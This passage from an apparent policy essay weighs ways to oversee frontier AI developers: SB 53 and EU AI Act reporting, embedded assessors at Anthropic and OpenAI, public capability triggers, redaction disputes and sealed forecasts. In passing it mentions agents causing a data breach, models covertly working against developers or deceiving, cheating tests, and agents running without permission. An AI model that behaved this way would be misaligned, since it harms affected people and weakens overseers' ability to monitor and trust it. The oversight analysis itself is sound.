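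No forecast of frontier capabilities would have drawn attention to Haiku 4.5, which was far from the frontier by July. Even a perfect forecast of incidents would give only a rate. If an outsider correctly expects a company's agents to cause one serious breach a year on average, at random times, the chance of at least one in any 84-day period is about 21%. A government might use that figure to decide how many investigators to hire, but Services Australia could not have learned from it to check its statistics portal in June.

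### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

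California's officials can therefore learn something about models that no outside forecaster has seen. But the company decides how to assess the risk and writes the summary, which is exempt from the state's public records law. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security from the documents they publish, but they have to describe the kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years.

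SB 53 also gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Medicare breach probably doesn't meet the law's definition, which requires physical injury, a catastrophe, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The false police tip doesn't seem to meet it either. If the 15-day deadline had applied to the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it did, but to California rather than Australia.

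The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model and report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, but it has to protect trade secrets, so the public sees mostly what companies choose to publish. The duties apply to models on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about whether they cover models that a company uses only internally.

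Outsiders can usually check whether these laws apply to a large model. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is five times California's threshold and 50 times the EU's, so the model would exceed both even if the estimate were four times too high.

### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an independent evaluator who works inside an AI company under an agreement on what to examine and publish. METR's investigation of Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, was an early example. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. METR saw internal records and scores for unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* says METR neither asked for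 nor received access to try those models.

Anthropic announced a broader arrangement in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive information. In its assessment of research acceleration, METR could disclose that Anthropic had required redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material.

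OpenAI's four assessors have narrower tasks. The table combines terms from the assessors' announcements with OpenAI's statements, which Mowshowitz quotes.

| Assessor | What it examines | Who publishes, and the main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Apollo publishes two reports. It can use what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
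| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and probably also how well its monitors work | METR publishes, and OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tests | Transluce publishes, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire publishes some findings, but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

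OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure periods, which can delay publication.

The restriction on Transluce matters most to forecasters. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that for six weeks from early December its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can read the models' raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, but they can publish only what they learn about released models. If they find that an unreleased model is far more deceptive than any public one, they can tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

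Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's, but the assessors can disclose its limits. Transluce will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If OpenAI declines to confirm something its staff told Apollo, Apollo can report that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential.

### When public triggers are enough

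Rules that depend on public trends are inexpensive, and anyone can check whether their conditions have been met. A company can't redact a score that Epoch AI measured on a public model, or threaten to withdraw from the arrangement. These rules also work when a company refuses to let assessors in. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

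But a model that nobody outside the company has tested can't set off a public trigger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on factors outside the model that benchmark scores don't measure, such as whether the company monitors all uses of the model and how it responds to a warning.

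An overseer can allow for unreleased models by setting a lower threshold for public ones. Suppose a regulator wants to act before any model has a time horizon of 80 hours. If the companies' internal models are 2.5 months ahead and horizons double every 3.6 months, the rule should apply once a public model reaches 50 hours. If the lead were seven months, as it was for GPT-4, the threshold would have to be 21 hours, which public models had already passed by November 2026. A safety margin therefore works only while the overseer knows roughly how large the lead is. If companies start waiting longer to release their best models, the rule will take effect too late without anyone outside knowing.

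A small amount of access could fix much of this. METR's investigation dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it. A regulator that received only this date and a few test scores for each model could calculate the lead and adjust its triggers without learning anything about how the company trained the model. It would need to audit some of the scores, though, because a company could test its models badly on purpose to avoid the triggers.

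Regulators also need access to investigate incidents and to measure how much AI is speeding up research. They can decide when to ask for it by using public triggers, such as public models being able to do a week's work without help.

### Can assessors stay independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Some of these ties are close enough that an accountant who had them would have to decline the audit.

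Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors get their authority from laws that a bank can't cancel, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

METR has described how such relationships affect its work. In early 2026 it examined the risk that AI agents inside four companies would start running without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, and none of them had the right to approve the final report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that a company could have withdrawn any time before approving the release of its information, and METR would not have told anyone. Readers can't know, then, whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It left out some unflattering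 claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

These are serious limits, but METR has criticised companies in public. It called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate. In November, it questioned whether Anthropic's July models were still below the company's warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. This is decent evidence that METR will contradict a company on a technical question, but nobody knows what it would do with a finding that could end its relationship with the company.

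Staffing may be the harder problem. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. If they did nothing but read transcripts, at one a minute each, they would get through about 250,000. The OpenAI search that found the Medicare breach covered billions of runs, more than 4,000 times as many. Outside assessors therefore have to rely on samples, automated searches, and company-built monitors. METR's plan to test those monitors may do more to catch the next breach than reading more transcripts would.

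Financial ties are a separate concern. Neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

A law could give assessors the authority they need by granting them a right of entry and funding them through a levy on all frontier companies. It would not increase the number of people who understand frontier training and have no personal ties to people at the companies. For now, readers can trust an assessor's conclusion more when the assessor lists which requests the company refused and when a second assessor with separate funding has examined the same evidence.

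### Who can see what companies redact?

In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White repeated the reason Anthropic had given METR, that the material could help rivals. He accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. METR had written that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

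Anthropic's worry about rivals is reasonable for training methods. If a method doubled the pace of progress and three competitors copied it, the whole field would speed up, which Amodei says he wants to avoid. Even a result disclosed without the method can help a rival a little by showing that an approach is worth trying.

The argument is much weaker for other kinds of information. An early warning about the Medicare breach would have helped Services Australia fix its server, and rivals could probably have learned nothing from it about training models. The risk that incident reports will give attackers ideas is a reason to warn the affected organisation privately rather than to wait. OpenAI published its pretraining losses while admitting that they would help competitors, so companies sometimes judge that the public benefit outweighs the help to competitors.

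Even for methods, the risk depends on who receives the information. Anthropic says that it gives evaluators deep access because it can't share everything publicly. A government agency with secure facilities could receive the same evidence for the same reason. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the material from Anthropic. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, so the case for sharing is strongest for a small technical agency and weaker for a full parliamentary committee. But at present, a private nonprofit chosen by the company can examine evidence that an elected committee can't.

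### Asking companies to record their forecasts

Overseers could also require companies to make dated predictions and score them later. Anthropic already makes such predictions and has shown METR its forecasts of a future model's results. The EU's Code of Practice contains a limited version of this. Signatories estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any they have now, and explain their assumptions. The estimates can be date ranges or probabilities, but the Code sets no scoring rule.

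In a fuller scheme, the regulator might ask the company before each large training run for probabilities on a fixed list of questions, such as whether the model will exceed a given time horizon or need a safeguard that no earlier model needed. The company could keep its answers secret by publishing only a hash, a short code computed from the document containing them. Any change to the document would change the code, so the company couldn't rewrite its forecast later without being detected. The regulator would have to allow only one forecast per question and require the company to reveal the document once the results are in. Otherwise, the company could file ten different forecasts and reveal only the best.

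A company that is 90% confident in each of its answers to 20 independent questions should be right about 18 times. If it is right only 14 times, its forecasts were almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about once in 90 attempts. But AI questions are closely related, so scoring a company's forecasts would take many more than 20 questions, preferably over several years.

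The results could be useful sooner than the scores. If a new model performs far above the level the company was 95% confident it wouldn't exceed, the company's staff understand their own progress less well than they believed. A regulator could treat this as a reason to inspect the model before staff use it widely.

The scheme gives companies a reason to misstate their forecasts if those forecasts trigger burdensome duties. Suppose a company believes there is a 60% chance that its next model will cross a danger threshold, and a forecast above 50% brings an audit. The company can avoid the audit by saying 45% instead. Stating *q* instead of the true belief *p* worsens the expected Brier score by (*p* − *q*)², which here is only 0.0225, and almost any company would accept that. A regulator should therefore attach duties to measured results and use the forecasts to learn how well the company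 understands its models. It should also allow for companies influencing the outcomes they forecast, for example by postponing a test until after the deadline.

### Regular tournaments

Sarma and colleagues also suggest supporting forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. Questions that resolve in six to 24 months are sensible because the answers depend more on the growth rate than on news of unreleased models, and because organisers can score the forecasts before the methods behind them are out of date.

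The rounds would have to be frequent. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if progress is fast. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow tenfold between annual rounds but only 1.8-fold between quarterly ones. They also want more conditional questions, because a government can't learn from an unconditional forecast what its decisions would change. An organiser could ask forecasters for the chance of a serious breach with and without a rule that keeps agents off the live internet during tests. However, only one of the two forecasts could be scored, because the government would either pass the rule or not.

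A tournament would give poor warning of sudden changes. Suppose a government had promised to act once forecasters put the chance of a 1.7-times research speed-up by November 2026 at 5%. Less than three months before that date, even the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project's model was below 4%, so the government would probably not have acted. A lower threshold would have caught this case, but it would cause many false alarms. For research speed-ups, measurements from inside the companies are a much better trigger than anyone's forecast.

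Tournaments could also provide the missing comparison between insiders and outsiders. Organisers could invite staff from each frontier company to answer the same questions as the public on the same day, and keep their answers sealed until the questions resolve. Staff with secret information would then have less reason to skip a question, because their answers would reveal nothing before it resolved. After several rounds, overseers could see which kinds of questions insiders had forecast clearly better. They could ask companies for access only on those questions and rely on public forecasts for the rest.
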